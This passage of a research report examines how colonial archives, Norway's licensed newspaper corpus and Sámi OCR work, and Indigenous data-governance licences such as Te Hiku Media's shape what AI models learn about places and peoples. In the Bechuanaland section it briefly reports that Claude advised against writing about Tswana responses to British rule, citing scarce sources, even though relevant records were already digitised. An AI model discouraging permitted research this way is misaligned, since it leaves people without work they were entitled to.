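effect = share of harmful captions for human zoos − share for the comparison photographs

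If 20 per cent of the captions for the villagers also made adults seem childlike, only about 7 of the 26.8 points for infantilisation would be specific to the human zoos.

### Describing a colonial source

A photograph of a human zoo is itself a colonial source, since the organisers chose the clothes, the huts and the poses. A caption that mentions people in front of huts may accurately describe a staged scene. The coding scheme lists "People in their huts" as cultural erasure, and that caption is wrong because "their" implies that the people lived there, as the organisers pretended.

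Seventeen of the photographs had legible captions printed on them. The paper stresses that Midjourney's description of people from Cape Lopez, in what is now Gabon, closely resembled the original caption, since both used the word "savages". But this is the case in which Midjourney seemed to respond to the printed caption, and copying a word from a picture is weaker evidence of a model's own associations than producing it unprompted.

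Details that were not in the photographs are better evidence. Midjourney added coconuts and palm trees to people it took for Hawaiians, boomerangs to those it took for Aboriginal Australians, and loincloths to Africans who were not wearing them. These details must have come from its training data, but their source could have been cartoons and holiday advertisements as well as colonial archives.

A colonial phrase should count as the model's own view only if the model doesn't attribute it. A chatbot that reports Hunter's remark about the "superstitious adoration and dread" of people in Sirmur, and names Hunter as the source, gives accurate information about a colonial official. If it describes the people that way without attribution, it presents his judgement as fact. Midjourney's describe function suggests prompts for making similar pictures, so its captions rarely have room for attribution.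 A fairer test would ask a chatbot to explain the photographs to a museum visitor and check whether it mentions who staged them and why.

Old pictures may also influence the images that AI programs generate. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, a study of Stable Diffusion, found that many of the program's images, particularly those about immigration and citizenship, looked as if they came from the nineteenth or twentieth century. The researchers suggest that developers may have relied on pictures whose copyright had expired, but they did not test this explanation.

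### A chatbot that speaks for 1930

The link to old text is much clearer for talkie, the model trained on English print from before 1931. In July 2026, Polay, Farr and Jack criticised its makers in *The Archive is Not a Toy* for presenting it to the public as a voice from 1930. Polay and Jack are doctoral students in history, and Farr is a doctoral student in computer science who works on historical documents.

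The critics asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Its answer was no, on the grounds that Black and white people should be kept separate. Another answer they quote describes women as intellectually inferior to men. The makers had added a program that hides flagged answers, but users can click a button to show them. The critics argue that a warning about inappropriate content is inadequate, and that it should explain that the answer reflects a narrow part of the past. Otherwise, they argue, a casual user might assume that everyone in 1930 thought this way.

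Their main argument is that the corpus leaves out many people's words. Elite white men probably wrote most of its English print. Many other people never published anything, libraries have not scanned everything that was published, and nobody has transcribed most of the digitised handwritten documents. Farr says that Levine and Radford consulted her five months before the release, but considered her questions about what the corpus would leave out to be beyond the scope of their work at the time.

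The critics inferred what kind of people wrote the training data, because the makers have not released it. An informal test by the historian Benjamin Breen supports their inference. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he describes asking 70 separate copies of the chatbot about their profession, age and home. Most of the answers described a man, a surprising number gave London as home, and typical professions were physician, journalist and gentleman. Some answers gave the profession as compositor, a skilled worker who set type for printers, so the voices were not all upper-class.

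Breen also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. A user who expects views from 1930 may therefore be getting those of an earlier generation. The etiquette manuals used in post-training may partly explain this, because Breen finds the chatbot more Victorian than the underlying model. For the same reason, the gentlemen it invents are not a reliable sample of the corpus's authors.

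Levine and colleagues built talkie for research, for example to learn which features of today's models come from human language in general and which come from the web. A model that refused to express the prejudices in its sources would be less useful for this purpose. They warn that talkie's answers may offend users. They used mainly English texts because they are native English speakers and could check the material, and they call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more perspectives.

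That defence works better for the downloadable research model than for a public chatbot that answers in the first person. A historian who wants to keep the prejudices can still agree with Polay and colleagues that the chatbot should say whose prejudices they are. But the two examples don't show how often talkie gives such answers, and neither concerns a colony.

Breen, who advised the makers as a volunteer, is more hopeful about such models. He would use them to explore what people of a period took for granted, but not to replace reading the sources. He also suggests training chatbots on court testimony or on incident reports by railway conductors in colonial India. This could add the words of people who never wrote a book, though a clerk or an employer would still have chosen how to record those words.

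### Keeping the colonial record

Polay and colleagues give a reason to keep old texts in training data, even if models learn this kind of language from them. Historians have used colonial ledgers to trace the lives of enslaved people, and have combined oral traditions with marginal notes in colonial documents to reconstruct Indigenous histories. Spivak and Moran needed the East India Company's letters to write about the rani, even though the officials who wrote them cared little about her.

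Photographs can be useful in the same way. *Navigating Alterity*, a Strange Fire Collective essay on the Jesup expedition's pictures, asks whether the Indigenous people in them had purposes of their own. The expedition's researchers wanted scenes of "traditional" life without Western influence, but their subjects could also affect what the camera recorded. Deleting the pictures would remove evidence of both the researchers' aims and their subjects' influence.

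Keeping such material has drawbacks. Alenichev and colleagues admit that by reprinting the photographs they put the same people on display again. If a document is removed from a training corpus, historians can still read it in the archive. But people who use a model to search old records or learn about colonial rule lose out, and the loss is greatest for places where officials wrote most of what survives.

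Deciding which descriptions are fair enough to keep is also difficult. An October 2025 article carried by NZCity, on AI images of Māori history, points out that defining fair representation is a political question as well as a technical one. One alternative is to keep the material and explain its origin. *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* describes a proposal called "data solidarity", under which a dataset's publishers explain how it was created and what biases shaped it.

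The Bechuanaland project shows that removing colonial records from a corpus would also remove some Tswana responses to British rule. Claude advised against writing about how people received the protectorate because Tswana voices were so scarce. Yet the project had already digitised the record of Warren's meetings, in which three Tswana leaders respond to the protectorate within months of its proclamation. These leaders were rulers speaking to a British commissioner, and their subjects may have thought differently.

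## Adding local books and licensed collections

The most direct way to narrow a gap in coverage of a place is to add text by people who live there. Their newer writing is usually in copyright, so developers need an agreement with the authors and publishers to use it lawfully. Norway has negotiated one for its newspapers, and the state pays for it.

### Norway's newspaper agreement

The agreement grew out of Mímir, the project in which copyrighted newspapers and non-fiction improved Norwegian models. According to NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, rights-holders followed the project through regular meetings, and in autumn 2024 they and the National Library worked out principles for a licence. On 19 December 2025 the library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers.

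Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* lists 23 organisations, including those of novelists, composers and comedy writers, but it covers only newspaper text, not books, magazines, the trade press or any pictures. The text must be more than a year old, so the cut-off date moves forward over time.

Norwegian law also allows extended collective licensing, in which an approved organisation can license works by people it does not represent. If Kopinor gets this approval, the library won't have to trace every freelancer who wrote for a local paper. Newspapers can opt out. Every three months, the library must also delete any articles that rights-holders have listed for reasons such as defamation or privacy, but neither step affects models it has already trained.

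The state pays 45 million kroner a year, adjusted for inflation, for at least two years. Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that publishers keep half and the other half goes to journalists who produce text. After deductions for freelancers and the national news agency, the journalists at each paper share its portion equally. A typical payment is 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, but it can approach 10,000 at small local papers, where fewer people share the money.

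The library may not pass the newspaper text on to others, but it can publish the models. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) lets anyone in the world use, modify and sell the models without paying a fee. It bars users from deliberately recreating the training text or running a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers.

In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an open letter to the culture minister, three rights-holders' representatives write that a books agreement is fully negotiated but that the government's proposed 2027 budget includes no money for it. They argue that books offer long arguments and specialist knowledge that newspapers lack. However, they have an interest in being paid, and de la Rosa and colleagues found that fiction may make a model worse. People in Norway can read digitised books published up to 2005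 online, but Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement* rules out using them to build AI training material unless the parties specifically agree to it.

### How much of the text is Sámi

In May 2026 the National Library of Norway (2026) released two versions of Borealis, a family of models. They differed only in that one was also post-trained on about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs for licensed newspaper articles. That version did slightly better on some measures. The comparison isolates the effect of practice in news writing, but it doesn't test what a model learns about Norway from decades of newspapers.

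The models that followed on 10 August also used newspaper text in pretraining. Later that month, the library's AI laboratory, NbAiLab, released a version called *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*. Its model card gives detailed word counts for the training text but no test scores, so it doesn't show how the newspapers affected the model's performance.

The government had asked for models in Sámi as well as in Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian. According to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, the August models were for Bokmål and Nynorsk. The newspaper agreement mentions Sámi only in its introduction, which calls for models based on "Norwegian and Sámi language, history, and culture". None of its clauses requires a minimum amount of Sámi text, and none of the 23 organisations is specifically Sámi. The word counts, before any repetition, show the result:

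| Source | All words | Words in Sámi languages |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed newspapers | 3.54 billion | 82,000 |
| Scanned books | 371 million | 2.35 million |
| GiellaLT, a collection for language technology | 21.7 million | 13.2 million |
| Whole corpus | 35.9 billion | 50.4 million |

The licensed newspapers contain 82,000 words of Sámi, about the length of one novel, or about 23 words in every million. The National Library of Norway's *Årsrapport 2025* predicted that its new models would understand both Norwegian and Sámi better, but so little text can hardly improve their understanding of Sámi much.

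The scanned books contain about a tenth as much text as the newspapers but 29 times as much Sámi. The unfunded books agreement may therefore matter more for Sámi than the newspaper agreement. The library has digitised about 3,000 Sámi books. If they averaged 30,000 words, they would contain 90 million words, nearly twice as much Sámi as the whole corpus now contains.

These figures are grouped by language, not by subject or author. Many Sámi people write in Norwegian, and a Sámi politician's article in a Norwegian-language newspaper is not counted in the Sámi figure.

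### Making Sámi print readable

A licence is of little use if software can't read the scans. Enstad, Trosterud and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of optical character recognition methods for Sámi texts*, tested the library's existing OCR text on 21 Sámi pages. They measured its quality by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct text

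The software's error rate was 18.7 per cent, or about 56 errors on a page of 300 words. It often replaced Sámi letters with Norwegian ones. For example, it read "á" as "å" 313 times out of 1,136.

To train better software, the team transcribed 58 pages of Sámi books and newspapers by hand, plus another 46 for choosing between versions of the software and testing them. The team also turned correct digital Sámi text into more than 300,000 images of printed lines, with different fonts and artificial dirt. These images didn't need transcribing because the team already had the text. For TrOCR, one of the three programs tested, adding the images to the hand-transcribed training pages cut the word error rate from 9.3 to 5.0 per cent on the pages used for choosing between versions.

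On the test pages, the best version of TrOCR had a word error rate of 3.0 per cent, or about nine errors a page. Tesseract, which is free and needs less computing power, had a rate of 4.7 per cent. Tesseract did best of the three programs on a separate set of dictionary lines, so the best program may depend on the material.

Enstad and colleagues don't report what the work cost. The main requirement was probably time from people who could check Sámi text. The team left out Skolt Sámi because its three apostrophe-like signs are hard to transcribe without some knowledge of the language. Older books are also harder to transcribe because they predate the standard spellings of the 1970s to 1990s and sometimes use other letters.

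### Volunteers choose the sources

Norway's library decides which newspapers its models learn from. BigScience, a research project that began in 2021 and had more than a thousand participants, asked volunteers to choose sources for their own languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, by Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, describes the resulting 1.6-terabyte corpus, which covers 46 human and 13 programming languages.

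The organisers held events with groups such as LatinX in AI and Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. Participants catalogued 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language or group of languages. Sources that participants chose supplied 62 per cent of the final corpus. A general web crawl supplied the other 38 per cent, partly because the chosen sources fell about a third short of the amount needed for the planned model.

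Speakers of the languages also helped clean the data by writing lists of words to detect pornographic spam. They were told to avoid general terms about sex. Their lists were more careful than the one used to filter C4, which removed a lot of harmless text.

Even so, languages that the project classed as African supplied 0.4 gigabytes of text, while those it classed as Eurasian supplied 1,322 gigabytes, about 3,300 times as much. The Eurasian total includes English and French, so African authors may have written some of it. But the ratio shows that inviting people to choose sources does not create text where little is online.

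Some technical rules also made small sources more likely to be left out. The project looked for the 614 chosen websites in Common Crawl's archive, but 48 were missing. It kept only ordinary web pages, not PDFs, and later removed every site with less than two megabytes of text. Two megabytes is roughly 300,000 words in English, so a village newspaper's website with 200,000 words would have been removed.

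BigScience used the corpus to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Dunn and colleagues tested smaller models from the same family, but only on English tweets, so their results provide little evidence about whether the volunteers' choices helped in the volunteers' own languages.

### Which African books are easy to get

Buying books from publishers would bring in more text, but perhaps not much from local presses. Harris (2025), in *AI and African Literary Studies*, argues that the study of African literature already leans heavily towards books in English that American and European publishers issued, often by writers who had emigrated. Harris, a literary scholar at Uppsala University, counted works about six African authors in the MLA International Bibliography, a large index of literary scholarship:

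| Author | Main language of the works | Scholarly works about the author |
|---|---|---|
| Chinua Achebe | English | 5,050 |
| J. M. Coetzee | English | 4,850 |
| Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o | English and Gikuyu | 2,800 |
| Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie | English | 1,300 |
| Shaaban bin Robert | Swahili | 128 |
| Mazisi Kunene | Zulu | 92 |

Coetzee and Kunene both came from South Africa, but the index has about 430 books on Coetzee and four on Kunene. Harris also found 7,295 dissertations on African literature in a commercial database. American universities had accepted 5,613 of them and African universities 815, including 758 in South Africa.

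These databases don't cover everything scholars write. The MLA index has ten dissertations on Adichie, for example, while the commercial database has 92. Many African journals and university collections are in neither, partly because some journals still appear only in print. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of African scholarship, but they are a useful guide to what a developer could easily obtain.

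Licensing deals may widen the difference. Harris cites agreements worth 10 million dollars to Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, and 23 million to Wiley. Both are large academic publishers, while most African university presses have too few titles to interest an AI company.

Harris assumes that models learn about copyrighted novels mostly from reviews and other secondary material, but did not examine a training corpus. The assumption is doubtful, because Books3 and the millions of pirated books that Anthropic downloaded suggest that developers have had copies of many of the novels. But pirate libraries also depend on what publishers have issued and readers have uploaded, so they may well have the same bias towards internationally published authors.

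Digitisation needs to cover newspapers and pamphlets as well as books. Harris notes that much African writing of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries appeared in these formats, while colonial libraries gave priority to written works in European languages. A project that scans only what those libraries catalogued as literature would miss much of this African writing.

### Repeating scarce text

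Even a large national collection is tiny compared with the corpora behind leading models. Suppose that a developer adds Norwegian text to 15 trillion tokens of other text, near the lower end of the published range for recent models. If the new text has *n* tokens and the model sees it *r* times, then:

share = *r* × *n* ÷ (15 trillion + *r* × *n*)

The table applies this to the word counts from NbAiLab, assuming 1.5 tokens for a Norwegian word and 2 for a Sámi one:

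| Text added | Tokens | Seen once | Seen 4 times | Seen 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed newspapers | 5.3 billion | 0.035% | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| All Norwegian text in the library's corpus | 38 billion | 0.25% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| All Sámi text in the library's corpus | 0.1 billion | 0.0007% | 0.003% | 0.007% |

Repeating a collection multiplies its share of the training data, but it adds no new facts, and the model learns less from each pass. Suppose the model first gives a village's name a probability of 1 per cent in one sentence, which gives a penalty of 4.6. If a few passes raise the probability to 50 per cent, the penalty falls by 3.9. Raising it to 95 per cent lowers the penalty by only another 0.6, and by then the model may have memorised the sentence. Memorising makes it easier for users to recreate the training text, which the Norwegian licence forbids them to do on purpose.

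The library repeated its scarce texts in the training data, so that those in Nynorsk and the smaller Sámi languages appeared ten times and those in Northern Sámi, the most widely spoken Sámi language, about three times. This raised Nynorsk's share of the words from 3 to 23 per cent, but the combined share of the Sámi languages only from 0.14 to 0.46 per cent.

Repetition also multiplies mistakes. The corpus has 13 million words labelled as Old Norse, the language of the medieval sagas, much of it from modern web crawls. Some of this may be real saga text, but language-detection software has probably mislabelled part of it. The library also repeated it ten times, so the model saw more than 130 million words with that label, almost as many as it saw of Northern Sámi.

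### Continuing to train an existing model

A developer can give local text a much larger share by training a finished model further. The library did this with Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. The licensed newspapers made up 13 per cent of the words in this further training, counting repetitions, compared with the tiny fractions in the table above.

Training an existing model further saves most of the cost of training a new one, but the model can lose old skills as it learns from new text. This is probably why the library's corpus includes about 1.6 billion words of computer code and mathematics. Sigma2, which provides the supercomputers, argues in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) that a small model refined for a particular field can outperform a far larger one there, but it gives no test results. Mímir's gain from copyrighted works was only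 0.6 per cent when training started from an existing model.

An existing model may also split words of a small language into many short tokens. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) describes a three-stage solution. The developers first made a new list of tokens suited to the local text, then adjusted the numbers that represent these tokens while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and finally trained the whole model. To find more Northern Sámi text, they followed links from the Sámi Wikipedia and continued through pages that software identified as Northern Sámi.

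The method produced a version of NorMistral, a Norwegian model family. When the National Library of Norway released Borealis in May, it reported that NorMistral was still very strong on some Sámi tasks. This suggests that deliberately collecting text in a small language can matter more than starting from a newer model, though the two families differ in many other ways.

The finished model also keeps much of what it learnt before the local text was added. According to the introduction to Norway's newspaper agreement, global technology companies rely largely on unlawful use of copyrighted works. But the agreement does not cover the text used to train the models the library starts from, and Google's selection of text still shapes Borealis. Adding newspapers from Finnmark, in Norway's far north, would not remove whatever Gemma had already learnt about the Sámi from old travel books.

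### Looking up an archive

A developer can let a model search a local archive when a user asks a question, much as assistants already search the web, instead of training the model on the archive. A single newspaper report may then be enough to answer the question, whereas a fact might have to appear many times in the training data for the model to learn it. The answer can also cite the article and its date, and the archive can correct or withdraw a document without anyone retraining the model.

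The search has to find the right passage first, and OCR errors make this harder. If errors fall on words at random, the chance that a phrase of *k* words has survived intact is:

(1 − word error rate)^*k*

The chance that three Sámi words are all correct is 54 per cent in the library's old OCR text and 91 per cent in the best new version. Names may be misread more often, since many contain the letters that the old software confused. Searching by meaning rather than exact wording would tolerate some errors, but the software for this may work poorly in Sámi.

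Users also need permission to search. The newspaper licence allows general chatbots, but a service that mainly summarised local papers would probably need a separate agreement with them. The American tests of web search showed that a model with access to sources can still give a wrong answer or leave a place out.

Search works well for rare facts, such as who chaired a village council in 1962. It has less effect on how a model writes or on the assumptions in its answers when nobody has asked about a particular place. A developer who wanted to improve these as well could continue training the model on whatever local text the law allows and use search for the rest.

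### Whose country is in a national collection?

A national collection can correct a foreign view of a country but still describe its minorities from the majority's perspective. Norwegian newspapers published while schools suppressed Sámi languages may well have defended the policy. Training a model on these papers will add information about Norway, and perhaps about what Norwegian officials thought of the Sámi.

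This objection is partly right, and the agreement does little to address it. The library chooses which publications to use, and it can ask to renegotiate if opt-outs leave the corpus unrepresentative in language, genre or period. These terms may preserve the collection's existing balance, but they don't improve it.

Leaving the newspapers out would not help the Sámi either, because Gemma and the web crawls would still supply descriptions by outsiders. A better response would be to add more Sámi books and test the models separately on Sámi history, with questions and judges from Sámi communities. Separate tests would show whether results for Sámi got worse even if those for Norwegian as a whole improved.

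Similarly, a large collection of Hindi books and newspapers might correct much of what Hunter wrote about India, but it could still contain very little from speakers of Sirmauri.

### Could a poorer country do this?

Norway has unusual advantages. Brygfjeld (2025), in slides for a library conference, lists more than 150 people working on digitisation at the National Library and over 70 in IT. About 20 positions are for AI, and the state also pays for computing. The newspaper licence costs about 8 kroner a year per inhabitant, which is a small sum in Norway but adds to the cost of decades of scanning. Even Norway's government has not funded a licence for books.

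The programme's method for Sámi OCR would be more useful elsewhere than its Borealis model. Anyone may download Borealis, but a model trained on Norwegian newspapers is of little use in Nairobi or Nahan. The OCR method needed only about 100 hand-transcribed pages and can run on free software, though it also depended on a large amount of correct digital text, which many languages lack. The Takri ledgers of the hill states are also handwritten, in a script that varies from clerk to clerk, so 100 pages would probably not be enough for them.

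Collective licensing might be the most valuable part to copy. None of Harris's small African presses can offer an AI company enough text on its own, and neither could most Norwegian local papers. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association negotiated for the papers together, and Kopinor signed the contract, so even Fjuken, a small local paper, receives a share. An organisation representing presses across several African countries could offer far more text than any one of them. It would still need a buyer, and if no state were willing to pay, the buyer might be one of the companies whose models the presses hoped to correct.

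## Data owned and governed by communities

Norway's licence pays authors and publishers, but the national library chooses the text and decides how to use it. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty want communities to make these decisions, because they hold that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. A community could then set conditions for the use of its recordings and books, or refuse to share them, as some do with sacred knowledge. Refusals may widen gaps in coverage, so the amount of text collected is a poor measure of whether this remedy works.

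### OCAP and CARE

First Nations in Canada drew up the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998, while they were running their own health survey. Ownership means that a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of a project, from choosing questions to publishing results. Access is the community's right to see information about itself, wherever it is, and to decide who else may see it.

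Possession means physically holding the data. It makes ownership, control and access easier to enforce, because a community whose records are on a university's server has to rely on the university to keep its promises. The principle suits a new survey, whose data the community can hold from the start, better than a printed book, which may already be in hundreds of libraries.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles:

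| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The data should help the people it came from |
| Authority to control | Those people decide how others collect and use it |
| Responsibility | Users must show how their work supports the community |
| Ethics | The community's rights and well-being come first, including in later uses |

CARE complements an earlier set of rules for scientific data called FAIR, which stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR concerns the data itself, such as whether a computer can find and read a file, while CARE concerns the people the data comes from. A spreadsheet of medicinal plants could meet all the FAIR rules but would fail CARE if the healers whose knowledge it records had never heard of it.

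A dataset can follow both FAIR and CARE, since FAIR allows restricted access. Open licences are harder to reconcile with CARE because they give everyone permission in advance, and a community generally can't withdraw it when someone invents a new use, such as training a chatbot. Neither OCAP nor CARE carries penalties of its own, so both depend on contracts, funders and institutions to enforce them.

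### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs jointly to five Māori tribes, or iwi. It began recording elders in the 1990s so that listeners could hear native speakers of Māori. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) traces the station's digital work to a meeting with elders in May 2013. About 84 per cent of the tribes' members live outside the Far North, and the station wanted them to hear the recordings.

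The station built its own website because the big platforms require users to give up some rights to what they upload. Transcribing the archive by hand was very slow, so in 2018 it obtained a government grant to teach computers to recognise spoken Māori.

According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the station first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. It then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. This produced more than 300 hours of speech with matching text.

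*Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by Te Hiku staff, describes the speech recognition software. Te Hiku trained the first version on nearly 400 hours of speech. For later versions, staff also transcribed recordings from the archive, and a senior language expert checked each transcript. The word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. If errors fall on words independently, the chance of transcribing a ten-word sentence without error rose from 4 per cent (0.73¹⁰) to 35 per cent (0.90¹⁰).

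NVIDIA, whose chips and free software Te Hiku uses, reports 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Accuracy on mixed speech matters because many Māori speakers switch between the two languages.

### Choosing whose speech counts

Te Hiku also made its own test, which has 37 speakers and about 89,000 words. The most important part uses recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, because the community wants to restore the sound of that generation's Māori. One new version recognised these elders' speech better but was slightly worse with younger and bilingual speakers. The team accepted that loss, though a company that had to satisfy customers would probably have made the opposite choice.

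Duncan and colleagues compared their test with the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech test built from translated Wikipedia sentences. The Māori part has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly. The translator described heavy traffic with a word that means physical or emotional weight. As Te Hiku's software improved on the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS.

Duncan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of native speakers in FLEURS. It could also mean that the software was specialising in the Māori of the far north, which they acknowledge their own test favours. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Te Hiku keeps its test private to protect the community's authority over it. Te Hiku does work with other Māori speech projects that get in touch.

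### What the licence permits and forbids

Te Hiku calls itself the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Under the licence, anyone who uses the data must respect the people it came from, and any benefit must return to them. Te Hiku does not release its Māori data openly, but it considers requests according to Māori custom.

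The terms differ from one tool to another:

| Tool | Who remains guardian of the data | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kaituhi, which transcribes recordings | The person or group that uploads them | No using it to build Māori datasets or language software |
| Papa Reo API, which lets other programs use the speech tools | The person or group that submits the data | The user's intentions must fit Māori customs and values |
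| Te Hiku's app for learners and contributors | Te Hiku | Te Hiku may use the data to improve its models |

The first three rows come, in order, from three Te Hiku Media licences: the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* and the app's own version. The licence also forbids uses that spy on people, discriminate against them or violate human rights, according to *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*, an article by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

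The ban on building datasets with Kaituhi stops a large company from using Te Hiku's software to produce training data for a rival. It may also stop a Māori researcher from using the software to transcribe family recordings and then training a small model on the transcripts. The researcher would remain guardian of the recordings but would presumably need Te Hiku's permission for the project.

The condition "Māori customs and values" is also much vaguer than an ordinary licence condition. Te Hiku calls the licence a living document and decides who meets the condition. This flexibility suits a community that wants to judge each request on its merits, but applicants can't know in advance whether they will qualify.

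### Offers from outside

In 2018 Lionbridge, an American translation company, offered to pay Māori speakers for work on speech recognition. Te Hiku's general manager, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected in 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational's forays* (2018) that such companies develop products in Indigenous languages and "sell that back". Lionbridge replied that technology often ignored minority languages, that its work would help Māori to develop, and that it opposed cultural appropriation.

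ITU reports that Te Hiku's team regarded Lionbridge's request as "indigenous data theft". Lionbridge had offered to pay volunteers, so the charge is hard to sustain if "theft" means taking something without the speaker's agreement. But under a principle of collective ownership like OCAP's, individual speakers can't sign away what belongs to the whole community. The dispute is partly about whether a language belongs to its individual speakers or to their community.

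*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (Chandran, 2023), published by Context, reports that Te Hiku has turned down several companies. The Māori language still ended up in commercial software. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The article reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than three times what Te Hiku had used for its first model.

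The true amount may be much smaller. OpenAI's researchers found that most of the audio labelled as Welsh in their translation data was really English, and the same error could have affected Māori. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes Te Hiku's language project, which asked where OpenAI had obtained Indigenous data and who had given it the right to build on it. Both questions apply even if the number of hours is wrong.

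### Who can speak for a language?

Not all Māori accept Te Hiku's position. The Māori scholar Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, praises the station's work but argues that it had a conflict of interest when it criticised Lionbridge, because both wanted to digitise the Māori language. Taiuru, who defined "digital colonisation" in 2015, found that only one of his ten criteria might apply to the dispute, and that it might apply to Te Hiku as well as to Lionbridge. In his view, the language does not belong to any person or tribe, or to Māori as a whole. It is an official language of New Zealand, and its survival depends on people everywhere using it.

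Taiuru is also more suspicious of the technology than Te Hiku is. He retells a traditional story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash, uses it to call her wind and refuses to give the voice back. He reads it as a warning about recording voices, whoever does the recording. He therefore wants the language to circulate freely, but not necessarily people's recorded voices, a distinction that is hard to maintain in a speech dataset.

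In October 2025, RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reported that Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of iwi (tribal) leaders concerned with data, had published a framework for government agencies. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, said that Māori data sovereignty was "not about restriction". Te Hiku answers to five tribes in the Far North, so it has a good claim to decide what happens to their elders' recordings, but a weaker claim to decide what happens to Māori in general.

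A developer could exploit such disagreements by negotiating with whoever asks for the least. But disagreement within a community is normal, and a publisher can refuse a contract without New Zealanders of European descent first having to agree about copyright. It is safer to treat each body as having authority over the material people have entrusted to it.

The question also arises when a government makes the agreement. Spano and Zhang (2025) compare Te Hiku's case with a partnership between Microsoft and the government of Nunavut, a mostly Inuit territory in northern Canada. In 2021 Microsoft added Inuktitut, the main Inuit language there, to its translation software. Nunavut's government has a democratic mandate to represent all residents, but it is not an Inuit organisation.

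### An African licence with two sets of terms

Two legal scholars, Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence to let communities share African-language data more freely with some users than with others. *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026) explains that users in Africa and other developing countries get terms similar to those of an ordinary open licence, which require them to credit the source and share adapted versions under the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also give something back before they use the data. This could be money, computing power, training or a part in the project, and the dataset's provider decides which.

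The licence responds to a weakness of open data. An ordinary open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, but only the company has the computers and staff to turn the data into a product quickly. By the time a local group has built something, the company may already have the customers. Tarkowski reports that some advocates of openness saw the licence as restricting access to a shared resource. He disagrees, but the Mozilla Foundation commissioned his report, and other Mozilla projects had supported the licence's development.

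The first dataset under the licence contains recordings of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. The dataset's page, Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam*, lists each speaker's county, dialect and age group, and the sentence the speaker saw on the screen. Contributors chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski wrote in April 2026 that no other dataset used it, but Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) had appeared under it in January. That dataset contains about 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda, all in English so far.

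National income is a crude way to decide which users owe a contribution. A student in Lisbon would owe one, but a well-funded start-up in Nairobi would not. As of April 2026, the extra terms did not apply to China, which has some of the world's largest AI companies. Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, wrote a related licence called Esethu that distinguishes only between Africa and everywhere else.

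Each new licence also makes it harder to combine datasets, and small languages need every dataset they have. van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, found that this is already a problem with standard licences. Nobody can publish a single dataset that merges material requiring adapted versions to stay under the same licence with material that bars commercial use. A clause against adaptations may even rule out tokenisation. If a project draws on *n* licences, somebody has to check this many pairs:

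pairs = *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Three licences make 3 pairs, and ten make 45. A company with a legal department can manage so many pairs more easily than a university team in Kampala, though these licences are meant to favour users like the university team.

### Labels for the Passamaquoddy recordings

In March 1890 Jesse Walter Fewkes, an American anthropologist, took a phonograph to Calais, Maine, and recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories on wax cylinders. The cylinders are among the earliest field recordings. They went to Harvard's Peabody Museum and later to the Library of Congress, so for most of the following century the Passamaquoddy could not easily hear these recordings of their ancestors.

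The library has since restored the sound and worked with the tribe on how to present it. When it put recordings online in 2018, it added Traditional Knowledge labels that the Passamaquoddy had chosen. Local Contexts, an organisation that helps Indigenous communities manage their heritage, developed the labels. The tribe uses one label to ask listeners to credit the Passamaquoddy, another to explain that the material is for education, and a third to ask people not to use it commercially. It gave each label a name and explanation in its own language.

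The labels have no legal force, but a community can attach one to material whose copyright belongs to somebody else or has expired, which it can't do with a licence. The catalogue no longer presents Fewkes as the only authority on the recordings. A community can use other labels to tell visitors that a song belongs to a particular season, or that only women should hear it.

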